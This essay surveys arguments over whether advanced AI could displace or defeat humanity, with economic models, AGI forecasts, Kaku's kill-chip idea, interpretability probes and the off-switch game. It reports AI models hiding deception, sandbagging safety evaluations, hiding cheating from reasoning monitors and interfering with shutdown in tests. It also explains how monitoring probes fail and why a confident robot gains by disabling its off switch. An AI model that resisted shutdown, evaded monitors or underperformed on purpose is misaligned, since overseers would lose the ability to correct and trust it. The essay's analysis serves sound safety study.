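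Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended the most pessimistic version for many years. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an early paper he wrote with Anna Salamon and others, starts from Good's intelligence explosion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares claim that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, every human will die.

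Yudkowsky and Soares's book tries to show that bad goals are likely, not just possible, which Bostrom had not done. They say that developers train a system until it behaves well on its training tasks, but cannot tell from the resulting numbers what goals it has. A system may pass every test while pursuing something that merely coincided with good behavior during training. They compare this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar contained energy. Humans then invented sweeteners that taste like sugar but contain almost no energy.

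On this view, a superintelligent machine would kill people without hating them, because it had other uses for the materials and energy they depend on or because they might build a rival. Engineers normally learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares also stress that people would get only one attempt at building such a machine safely, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

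The comparison with evolution supports the claim that training can produce unintended goals, but it is less convincing as a guide to how far those goals will differ from the intended ones. Unlike evolution, developers can test a system, retrain it and look for signs of trouble inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares think these methods will fail once a system is intelligent enough to see through the tests. Their near-certainty depends on that prediction, and other researchers who accept most of the argument give much lower odds.

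### Competition without hostility

Machines that never disobey could also displace people. The roboticist Hans Moravec described such a future in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected robots to match human intelligence by about 2040 and then outcompete people. He saw them as the next stage of evolution, descended from human culture instead of human genes. Unlike most of the writers discussed here, he welcomed the prospect.

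In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, describes how natural selection could lead AI to displace humans. Natural selection can occur outside biology wherever there is variation, traits are passed on, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet these conditions because developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones and keep those that do well. Hendrycks concludes that competitive pressure will favor systems that take over human roles, gain influence and put their own continuation ahead of human interests.

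Competition can remove human oversight even if no one makes a bad decision or intends that result. Suppose two shipping companies use similar AI systems, but only one has a manager approve every route and price. The other is faster and cheaper without this step, so it wins customers. The careful company can then drop the approvals or go out of business, and either way shipping ends up without human oversight.

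But people do much of the selecting, and they don't select for performance alone. Companies drop products that embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits, and breeders have made dogs more docile than wolves. Hendrycks's conclusion follows only if the rewards for speed and influence are stronger than the rewards for obedience, which may be the case during a war or intense price competition but not in a hospital.

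*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument to whole societies. It claims that humans could permanently lose their influence through small improvements in AI, without a sudden leap or hostile machines. Economies, governments and cultures have looked after people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. That need shrinks as machines take over the work. A government funded by taxes on automated companies, for example, has less reason to fear a strike than one funded by taxes on wages. People would then find it harder to use politics to protect their place in the economy, and as that place weakened, they would lose more political influence.

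*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns this account into a flowchart in which AI becomes capable, its use spreads, people lose their jobs, and they eventually cannot afford basic necessities. The paper classifies this as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and no single decisive event. It therefore looks for remedies later in this sequence, in how society adopts AI and in making sure that people's needs are met.

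People who lose their jobs go hungry only if they have no other claim on what the machines produce. People own shares, receive pensions and vote for taxes, and an economy full of productive machines could support everyone in it many times over. Most people would therefore become destitute only if they lost their political power as well as their wages. Kulveit and colleagues at least explain how that could happen, rather than simply forecasting unemployment.

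Another weakness is the assumption that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds this assumption in two scenarios, one by Kasirzadeh and the other by Kulveit and colleagues, in which humans gradually lose power. Building advanced AI takes enormous investment, stable supplies of chips and electricity, and governments that permit it. If millions of people lost their incomes, companies would lose customers and governments would face unrest, and either could slow progress. Machines might eventually do without human customers, but the scenarios require progress to continue until then.

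### How quickly a share of the economy can change

A simple calculation shows how a peaceful displacement could seem slow for years and then go quickly. Suppose machines run 1 percent of all economic activity at the start and humans run the rest, and the machines' part grows 30 percentage points a year faster than the human part. The 30-point figure is chosen for illustration, and the growth rates compound continuously rather than once a year.

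The ratio of machine-run to human-run activity starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 99 to 1 when machines run 99 percent, so it must rise by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. If the ratio grows at a continuous rate of 0.3 a year, this takes ln(9,801)/0.3 years, where ln is the natural logarithm, or about 30.6 years.

| Years from the start | Share run by machines |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 8.0 | 10% |
| 15.3 | 50% |
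| 22.6 | 90% |
| 30.6 | 99% |

After eight years, machines still run only a tenth of the economy, and many people would see no cause for alarm. Less than 15 years later, they run nine-tenths of it. The timing depends heavily on the difference in growth rates. The whole change takes about 92 years if the gap is 10 percentage points, and about 306 years if it is 3.

A falling share also need not mean a falling standard of living. If human-run activity grows at 2 percent a year and machine-run activity at 32 percent, human-run activity is about 85 percent larger by the end of the period, even though it is then only 1 percent of the total. People become poorer only if the machines bid away or take scarce things that humans need, such as land, energy and water.

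The model leaves out most of what would decide the outcome. It keeps the growth gap constant, although machines might run short of electricity or depend on jobs that only people can do. It treats the two parts of the economy as separate, although each buys from the other. It also leaves out ownership. An automated factory counts as machine-run even if its profits go to human shareholders who can close it, so machines could run 99 percent of the economy while humans still controlled it. The calculation shows only how long people might have to make rules about ownership and control if growth were that uneven.

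### Machines that leave, or stop serving

In *Mind Children*, Moravec also imagined that machines would work for people for a while and then go out into the universe to make their own way, as grown children do, while humans gradually faded away on Earth. This sounds milder than a war or an economic defeat, since machines that had left for other stars would not compete with humans for farmland.

Bostrom's reasoning about resources suggests that superior machines would be unlikely to leave Earth to humans. He expects a superintelligence without serious rivals to send self-reproducing spacecraft in every direction, because a single successful probe could start the settlement of much of the observable universe. Its infrastructure would spread in a growing sphere centered on the home planet, which the machines would probably develop first. A machine would need Earth's mines, power stations and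 factories to build its first spacecraft, and expanding into space would give it no reason to give them up.

A machine with the whole solar system at its disposal might spare people if it had even a very slight concern for them, because it would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone. Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass and receives less than a billionth of its light. A machine with no such concern would have no reason to give up even that much. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would darken Earth unless it deliberately left a gap. It might also consider people a threat, because anyone who had built one superintelligence could build another, and it could protect itself by disabling them before it left.

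Superior machines would leave without much harm to humans only if they cared a little about people or were bound by an agreement they could not break. Otherwise, they would compete with humans for the same materials and energy while also pursuing their interest in space. Relying on them to leave peacefully is therefore a weak plan, because it requires the same success in shaping their goals that would have made them safe to live with.

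Machines could also stop serving people without leaving. If they took nothing, this would be neither conflict nor competition. People would still have the land, the buildings and the power stations, but they might no longer know how to run them. Butler asked his readers to imagine that all the animals in Great Britain except man died while the country was cut off from foreign trade. The loss of human life would be fearful, he wrote, although no animal would have attacked anyone. He meant to show how badly machines would fare without people, but the comparison applies equally well to people without machines.

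The harm from such a withdrawal would depend on how much people had forgotten and how quickly they could relearn it. The machines' intelligence would matter little, since a simple system that everyone relies on could cause a worse collapse than a brilliant one that few people use. It is also hard to see why a goal-seeking machine would just stop. If it switched to another goal, it would presumably use its computers and electricity for that, and people would again be competing with it for resources. A pure withdrawal looks more like a breakdown or the effect of a successful kill switch, and people who shut down every machine they depend on would suffer the same harm as if the machines had abandoned them.

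### Where the argument depends on people

The argument requires all five premises to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who thinks each premise is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, should put the conclusion at only about 33 percent. However, the argument describes alternative routes to the same outcome and does not need all of them. An intelligence explosion is important to the fear of a sudden conflict, but gradual disempowerment does not require one, so much of the argument would still apply if machines were proven unable to improve themselves rapidly.

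Some of the premises are hard to dispute in their modest forms. Resources help with most goals, and a very capable planner could in principle have a goal that ignores people. Sceptics dispute the stronger claims that machines will surpass people in everything, that competition will force everyone to build them, and that training will give them harmful goals which they pursue over long periods.

The argument depends most on the claim that people will fail to stop or correct the machines in time. Even if all the other premises were true, humans would still be safe if they could reliably change a machine's goals, switch it off or limit what it owns. Most of the argument's defenders allow for this possibility. Omohundro defines his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and Good made the outcome depend on whether the machine is docile.

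In a conflict, a shutdown plan fails if a machine defeats its off switch or hides its goals until the switch no longer matters. Engineers can test parts of that in advance, at least on systems weaker than the ones people fear. If machines displace humans peacefully, the plan fails because nobody is willing to use a working switch, since each company and country would lose by going first. Better engineering would not help with that, and Good seems to have had something similar in mind when he gave up hope in 1998.

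## The argument that the fear is misplaced or premature

Sceptics rarely deny that machines could become very capable, but they doubt that such machines would seek power, that they will spread too fast for people to control, that human work will lose its value, or that any of this will happen soon. If correct, some of these objections would mean that there is no danger, and others only that it will come later.

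### Whether a clever machine would want power

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, objects that intelligence is only the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and that the goal must come from elsewhere. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. He thinks that people who expect robots to overthrow their masters are projecting the psychology of ambitious men onto machines. He attributes the urges of despots and serial killers to natural selection in one species of primate, and argues that intelligence does not require them.

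In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Facebook, argue that AI systems can be intelligent without a survival instinct. Animals got that instinct from natural selection, but AI systems did not evolve that way, so their makers can leave it out. Zador and LeCun add that the wish to dominate varies even among intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans live mostly alone.

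The pessimists accept much of this, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. The main disagreement is whether a machine must want power before it will seek it.

LeCun argued about this with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in a 2019 exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell imagined a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. With a 1 percent chance of being switched off, the robot delivers the coffee 99 percent of the time if it leaves the person alone and 100 percent of the time if it presses the button. Pressing the button is the better plan, for the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot might disable its switch.

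Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If an attack carries a 5 percent chance that other people destroy the robot before it delivers the coffee, attacking lowers its chance of success to 95 percent, and the robot does better to leave the person alone. This protection weakens as robots get better at avoiding retaliation. Zador also pointed out that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, since it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he wants to prevent that too.

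LeCun gave several other reasons not to worry. The robot has no reason to survive after it has delivered the coffee. Its designers would build safeguards into its objective and keep the ability to add more. Even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, just as a person can be killed by a virus despite being infinitely more intelligent. People could also build a specialized machine to defeat a rogue one, and LeCun thinks the specialized machine would always win if the two had similar computing power.

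The point about finished errands does not apply to a robot that keeps an office supplied with coffee, because there is always another cup to fetch. The argument for a specialized defender is also doubtful, because a defender has to anticipate whatever a rogue machine might try. That is a broader task than chess, where a specialized program may beat a general one. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher in the debate, understood Russell to be worried that the defenders would have weapons and might also have faulty objectives.

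LeCun's argument about safeguards is stronger. He compared leaving them out to building cars without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid. He also said that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks and later changed other objectives that caused trouble. Russell thought this example proved his own point, because capable engineers had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Both arguments have merit. People can correct a bad objective if the system allows it and they survive the first mistake, but good engineers do not always foresee which safeguards they need. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests.

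Bengio suggested that the two sides might accept different levels of risk. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, and Russell did not. With about eight billion people alive, a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone means an average loss of eight million lives, so even the risk that LeCun and Zador seemed to accept is a strong reason to work on safety.

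If Pinker and LeCun are right, machines will not rebel on their own, so the fear of a robot war is mostly unfounded, though obedient machines could still displace people.

### Slow change under ordinary institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt those products. Even when methods improve suddenly, organizations change slowly. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factories gained much from it only after their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines, trained workers differently and gave them more autonomy.

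Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as their risk of committing a crime. Most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex systems can fail in ways that testers miss. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and by then the doctor no longer needed a warning.

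Many people can also use a technology without using it much. The essay cites a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. These figures are two years old, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. But in May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson found that employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI cannot yet fully do any job that existed in 2022, not even a translator's.

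People can lose work long before a machine can do the whole job. If AI does four-fifths of a translator's work, one translator can do what five did before, and the other four lose their jobs unless customers order five times as much. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay itself mentions substantial job losses among translators and copywriters.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organizations to stay in control, and more and more human jobs to consist of supervising AI. They think governments can regulate new dangers as they appear. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules introduced circuit breakers, kill switches that halt trading when prices move too sharply, and the industry has adapted to them.

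The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think such comparisons will soon stop being useful. Their *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years, AI will begin to improve itself in a loop that overturns any present estimate of its limits. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better software alone can achieve this. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because nobody can safely let them learn from unlimited crashes.

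The two sides nevertheless agree on what would count against the slower view. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will not be a normal technology if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. They also admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

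Both sides also say that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, and that current systems should not control nuclear weapons or data centers. They want ways of controlling AI that work even if a system has bad goals. So even sceptics who believe that ordinary institutions can manage AI want those institutions to keep a working means of control.

Slow adoption offers little protection against deliberate attacks. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can use a new AI ability without waiting for organizations to adopt it. They hope to limit the damage by making society more resilient.

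Slow change also gives people more time to prepare for gradual displacement, but does not rule it out. That danger disappears only if Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that people will still be in control at the end.

### Whether people would still earn a living

Automation has not caused lasting mass unemployment so far. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, acknowledges that average wages and living standards have risen over two centuries of automation, although he thinks AGI may break the pattern. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* observes that new tasks for people seem to have appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones.

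Economists also argue that human labor would still have value even if machines became better than people at everything, because of *comparative advantage*. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if doing it means giving up less other work than it would for someone else. *AGI will not make labor worthless* gives the example of highly skilled people who would be better than anyone else on an assembly line. They cannot teach at a university while working there, so it makes sense to leave the assembly line to others.

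Suppose an AI system can produce either $500 worth of research or five sets of accounts in an hour, while a human bookkeeper can produce either $10 worth of research or one set of accounts. The AI is 50 times as good at research and five times as good at accounts. But every set of accounts it prepares costs its owner $100 in lost research, and the bookkeeper gives up only $10 worth of research to prepare one. Both the owner and the bookkeeper therefore gain if the AI does the research and the owner pays the bookkeeper between $10 and $100 for each set of accounts.

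The high wage depends on AI time being scarce. The owner has to give up research to have the AI prepare accounts only because no other AI system is free to prepare them. If companies can build more systems, they will keep doing so until an extra hour of AI time is worth no more than it costs to supply. If that hour costs $5 in hardware and electricity, AI can prepare five sets of accounts for $5. Nobody will then pay more than $1 to a person who takes an hour to prepare one set.

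An employer will generally pay no more for an hour of human work than the value of an hour of AI time multiplied by the person's output as a share of the AI's. The bookkeeper's share is one-fifth. Someone who needs $32 a day and works eight hours has to earn $4 an hour.

| Value of an hour of AI time | Highest hourly wage for the bookkeeper | Enough to live on? |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $100 | Yes |
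| $100 | $20 | Yes |
| $20 | $4 | Barely |
| $5 | $1 | No |

Wages therefore fall below the cost of living when AI time is so cheap that people cannot earn $4 an hour in any job. If an hour of AI time costs $5, a person must be at least 80 percent as productive as the AI in some job to earn $4. The bookkeeper has a comparative advantage in accounts in every row of the table. Comparative advantage can help people choose their work, but it does not guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on.

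A critic responding to *AGI will not make labor worthless* imagines robots that can do any job for about a twentieth of what a person costs. To compete, people would have to accept a 95 percent cut in wages. The critic thinks even 100 million humanoid robots a year would be a shock to workers, and compares that number with the 90 million cars the world already makes annually.

Cheap machines would also make many goods cheaper, so people might be able to live on less than $32 a day. But food and housing require land and energy, which Barnett expects to become the main constraint in the long run because investment cannot create more of them. He guesses a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100, though these odds depend on how soon AGI arrives.

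Some customers will always prefer a person to a machine. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives entertainment, professional sports and companionship as examples. It also points out that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer horses than before the car. Nothing in economics guarantees enough jobs that call for a person for everyone who wants one.

Theory alone does not show whether full automation would raise or lower total wages. Total wages equal the economy's output multiplied by the share that goes to workers, and full automation would probably raise output while shrinking that share. If the share fell from 60 to 3 percent, total wages would halve with a tenfold rise in output and grow by half with a thirtyfold rise.

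Comparative advantage is a reason not to fear losing all paid work only if AI time remains scarce or people stay nearly as good as machines at something useful. Otherwise it protects wages only until companies have built enough machines. The principle also assumes that the stronger side trades for what it wants, so it offers no protection from a machine that can take what it wants, such as land, without trading.

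### Fast software and slow robots

In 2010 Michio Kaku expected machines to become about as intelligent as monkeys by around 2100. As of late 2026, that forecast looks far too cautious for software, because AI agents now complete programming tasks that take skilled people many hours.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this by timing skilled people on software tasks and finding how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below a chosen level. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80 percent success rate in May 2026. The highest figure on April 20 had been 1.5 hours. At a 50 percent success rate, METR put the model's limit at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure limits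 above 16 hours.

These hours are the time a person would need, and the model may be much faster. At an 80 percent success rate, one attempt in five fails, so a project that needed ten such tasks in a row would succeed only about 11 percent of the time if nobody corrected any mistakes. Many jobs also depend on unwritten knowledge, which self-contained programming tasks do not test.

AI agents can do very well at hard tasks and still be unreliable at easy ones. Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI Futures forecasters write in a joint statement that even at the end of 2029, agents might not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient time but would not book a flight to London by mistake.

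METR's software tasks do not measure how well a robot can see, move or handle objects. Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Physical skills are hard to learn by trial and error because mistakes can hurt people, which is also why self-driving cars took so long. A program can lose a million games of chess without harming anyone, but a robot learning to cook could burn someone by dropping a single pan of hot oil. Kaku's forecast may still be about right for physical skills.

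Videos from manufacturers are poor evidence of what robots can do. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues showed why in May 2026, when they examined a software demonstration. Google had claimed that a team of AI agents built an entire operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google did not say how many attempts it had made or release the code the agents wrote. Kapoor and his colleagues still counted the demonstration as further evidence that agents can work alone for very long periods on some tasks. A film of a robot folding laundry raises similar questions about how many attempts the makers filmed, whether a person was steering the robot, and whether it could do the same in someone else's house.

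Robots' limited abilities give people some protection for now. As long as only humans can repair power stations and run chip factories, a machine that got rid of humans would soon stop working. But an AI agent without a body can hire people, break into computers or give orders to existing machines, so the limits of robots delay a war with humanoid robots far more than they delay trouble from software.

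### When experts expect it

Pinker joked in 2015 that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, "just as it always has been". He also called progress "hype-defyingly slow" and expected people to have plenty of time to correct mistakes. That description no longer fits progress in software, and some forecasters now expect human-level AI between 2030 and 2040, the range given in his joke.

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions). It asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The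 table's dates for the AI Futures Project are those that three of its forecasters reported for strong AGI in the 2025 joint statement.

| Forecaster | What they are predicting | Condition | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Its superforecasters | The same | The same | 2047 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Strong AGI | None stated | 2030 |
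| Thomas Larsen | Strong AGI | None stated | 2033 |
| Eli Lifland | Strong AGI | None stated | 2035 |

The experts' forecast looks earlier than it is because it assumes that AGI will arrive. The median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100, so a 50 percent chance by 2050 if it arrives is only about 40 percent overall. On the same condition, the experts gave a 75 percent chance by 2065, or about 60 percent overall. Interpolating between these dates puts an unconditional 50 percent chance in the late 2050s, although this treats the panel's separate medians as one person's views.

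The main difference is that the AI Futures forecasters expect AI to speed up AI research dramatically. The institute also adds a smaller delay by requiring most of its panel to agree. Definitions probably do not explain most of the gap, since Strong AGI sounds at least as demanding as the institute's version, yet its forecasters expect it earlier.

Neither group's record settles the matter. The three AI Futures forecasters gave medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published *AI 2027* in April 2025, then moved them to later dates that year. The institute's panel, by contrast, has underestimated progress. Its median expert predicted that the longest METR task at 80 percent success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and Mythos came within 20 minutes of that in May.

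These forecasts are about intellectual work and include no estimate of when robots will be able to do physical jobs. They also do not predict a takeover. In the institute's survey, 57.5 percent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public.

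## A chip that shuts the robot down from inside

In an interview that Big Think recorded on September 29, 2010, the physicist Michio Kaku said people should put a chip in each robot to shut it down if robots "get murderous thoughts." He thought people would need the chip once machines were as clever as monkeys, probably around the end of the century, because monkeys can make their own plans and don't have to listen to anyone.

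Kaku gave much the same answer to a question on Reddit in February 2018. *Robots will need 'chipping' to stop murderous thoughts* (Rivers, 2018) quotes him as saying that robots could barely walk across a room at the time but might become dangerous, and even replace humans, near the end of the century. He did not expect the chip to work forever, and suggested that people merge with robots once the machines can evade every fail-safe, perhaps centuries from now.

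His test for danger was whether a machine can make its own plans. AI agents already do this, so by that test people need the chip much sooner than he expected. They also need it first for software, which has no robot brain to put a chip in.

Kaku said that Asimov had advocated something similar with the Three Laws. Both safeguards are inside the robot, but Asimov's laws guide the robot's decisions, so a robot that follows them can keep working. Kaku's chip doesn't interfere until the robot makes a violent decision, and then it shuts the robot down. The robot therefore doesn't have to understand or accept any law, but the chip has to detect a violent decision before the robot carries it out.

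If a chip could detect that its robot had become dangerous and shut it down, the chip would have clear advantages over other kill switches. It could act within a fraction of a second, while a person might need minutes to notice a problem. It would work in a tunnel or during a radio failure because it would need no outside signal. It would also leave harmless robots running, so a hospital would not lose all its robots because one had become dangerous.

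### A sensor, a rule and a power cut

A kill chip needs a sensor that reads the robot's internal state, a rule for deciding whether that state is dangerous, and a power cutoff that the robot does not control.

The power cut is the easiest part to build. A fuse melts when the current is too high, whatever the appliance is doing. Engineers could likewise put the robot's cut-off on a separate circuit that accepts no commands from the robot's computer. This would protect the cut-off from software, but a robot with hands and tools could still tamper with it.

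Cutting the power can hurt people, for instance if the robot is carrying a patient downstairs. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask what a system should do if it is running heavy machinery when it is told to shut down. An immediate stop might endanger people nearby, but taking down a half-finished building before stopping might keep parts of the system running for hours or days. Brakes that lock a robot's joints when the power fails would solve some of these problems. A more complicated stop needs a computer to manage it, and the chip has just classified the robot's own computer as dangerous.

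The sensor has to be in the hardware that runs the robot's model. If the model runs in a distant data center, a chip in the robot's body can only read the commands that arrive. Engineers would have to put the sensor in the data center and send the stop order from there, so the chip could no longer shut the robot down without an outside signal.

A simple rule about the robot's surroundings or movements is enough for some dangers. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong mention an automatic trigger that recognizes when a robot is at the edge of a cliff and makes it step back or stop moving. A chip could similarly cut the power to an arm that moves too fast near a person. Such rules work only for dangers that designers have thought of and can measure from outside.

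Kaku's rule is about thoughts, so it doesn't cover the danger he considered most urgent. In the World Economic Forum's *Physicist Michio Kaku has some powerful predictions for the future* (2018), he says that the machines to worry about today are automatic weapons, which might keep shooting at human forms after a mistake or a short circuit. A chip designed to detect murderous thoughts would detect nothing unusual in such a weapon, because its makers built it to recognize people and fire at them.

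### What researchers can read inside a model

When an AI model runs, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Its owner can record all of them, but it is hard to tell what they mean. Interpretability researchers try to work this out, and they have found that models represent many features of a situation internally. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad gives theft and dangerous animals as examples of what a model may learn to recognize. He uses this finding to argue that models can apply what they have learned to new situations.

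The closest tool to Kaku's chip is a probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is too high. Researchers find the weights from examples they have already labeled, such as honest and deceptive answers. A probe needs very little computing power, so it could check every step a robot takes.

In 2025 Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, tried probes on a version of Meta's Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In some of the tests, the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. A probe set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat answers caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers. Apollo still considered this too weak for a robust defense.

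Other methods reveal more but are far too slow for a chip. Anthropic's researchers traced some of the steps one of its Claude models took to reach its answers, and reported in 2025 that the model chose a rhyming word before writing the line that led up to it. This is encouraging because people can sometimes see a plan before the model acts on it. But the method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a person needed hours to understand what happened on a prompt of a few dozen words.

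Probes can also fail in conditions they weren't built for. Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that probes for detecting misuse of its Gemini models worked less well on inputs much longer than those used to develop the probes. A robot that works all day would produce a very long record, and a dangerous plan might develop slowly over that time.

There are no real examples of robots deciding to commit murder, so researchers would have to develop the probe on staged ones, and it might learn to recognize the staging. It would also have to distinguish thinking about violence from intending it. A robot nurse that takes a knife away from a confused patient has to represent the possibility of a stabbing in order to prevent one. The probe might also miss Omohundro's chess robot, which could do great harm while thinking only about chess.

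Using the chip to choose which robot designs to keep could make it less reliable. OpenAI reported in 2025 that when it penalized a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, the model learned to cheat without writing about it. If manufacturers scrap every design that sets off the chip, some of the remaining designs will be harmless, and others will be dangerous in ways the chip can't detect.

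### A thousand false alarms for ten dangerous robots

Even a very accurate chip would mostly stop harmless robots if dangerous ones were rare. Suppose 10 of a million robots are dangerous, and the chip catches 99 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. It would stop about 10 dangerous robots and 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 percent of its shutdowns would be correct.

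Reducing false alarms would change this figure a great deal, while catching the last dangerous robot would barely affect it. The table shows the effect of fewer false alarms for the same million robots and 99 percent detection rate.

| Harmless robots wrongly flagged | Harmless robots stopped | Dangerous robots stopped | Shutdowns that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
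| 0.01% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Apollo's probe had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per answer, and a robot's chip would have to run a new check many times a day. If such chips wrongly flag 0.1 percent of harmless robots each day, and each day's errors are independent, they will stop about 31 percent of those robots within a year.

Few people would object to a thousand false alarms if each wasted an hour of work and each dangerous robot the chip stopped would have killed someone. But if one false alarm in a hundred kills somebody, because the robot was driving a car or assisting in an operation, the chip causes about as many deaths as it prevents. Manufacturers could reduce this risk by making the chip slow the robot down and call a person, but then it would no longer shut the robot down immediately.

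The example also assumes that robots become dangerous one at a time. If a million robots run the same model, one bad update could make them all dangerous at once. Their chips would probably be identical too, so if one chip missed a warning sign, the others would also miss it.

### Why a robot might defer to a person

A chip that works perfectly is still useless if the robot removes it. Some current models have interfered with a shutdown in contrived tests, although Financial Express points out that such tests do not show that they would resist one in the real world. Researchers have therefore looked for goals that would give even a very capable machine a reason to leave its off switch alone.

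*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) proposes a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, where U is negative if the action is harmful. It can act immediately without asking the person, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

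A rational person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the probability-weighted average over everything the robot considers possible. Without the person, the robot must make one choice for all these possibilities, so it gets only max(E[U], 0), which is never more than the value of waiting.

Suppose the robot estimates that the action has a 0.8 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.2 probability of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, because the person knows whether the action is good and blocks it if it is bad. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone.

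Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e, or 8 − 12e. This is more than 4 only if e is below one-third. Hadfield-Menell's group gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Showing a big red off switch to the toddler, who is very likely to press it for no good reason, would be irresponsible.

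The robot also has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident. In the next table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −20, and only the probability the robot gives to the good outcome changes.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
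| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain whether its action is good gains nothing from human oversight, even if the person never makes mistakes. If there is any chance that the person will stop a good action by mistake, the robot does better to disable its off switch. It has the same incentive when it is certain but wrong, which is when people most need to be able to switch it off.

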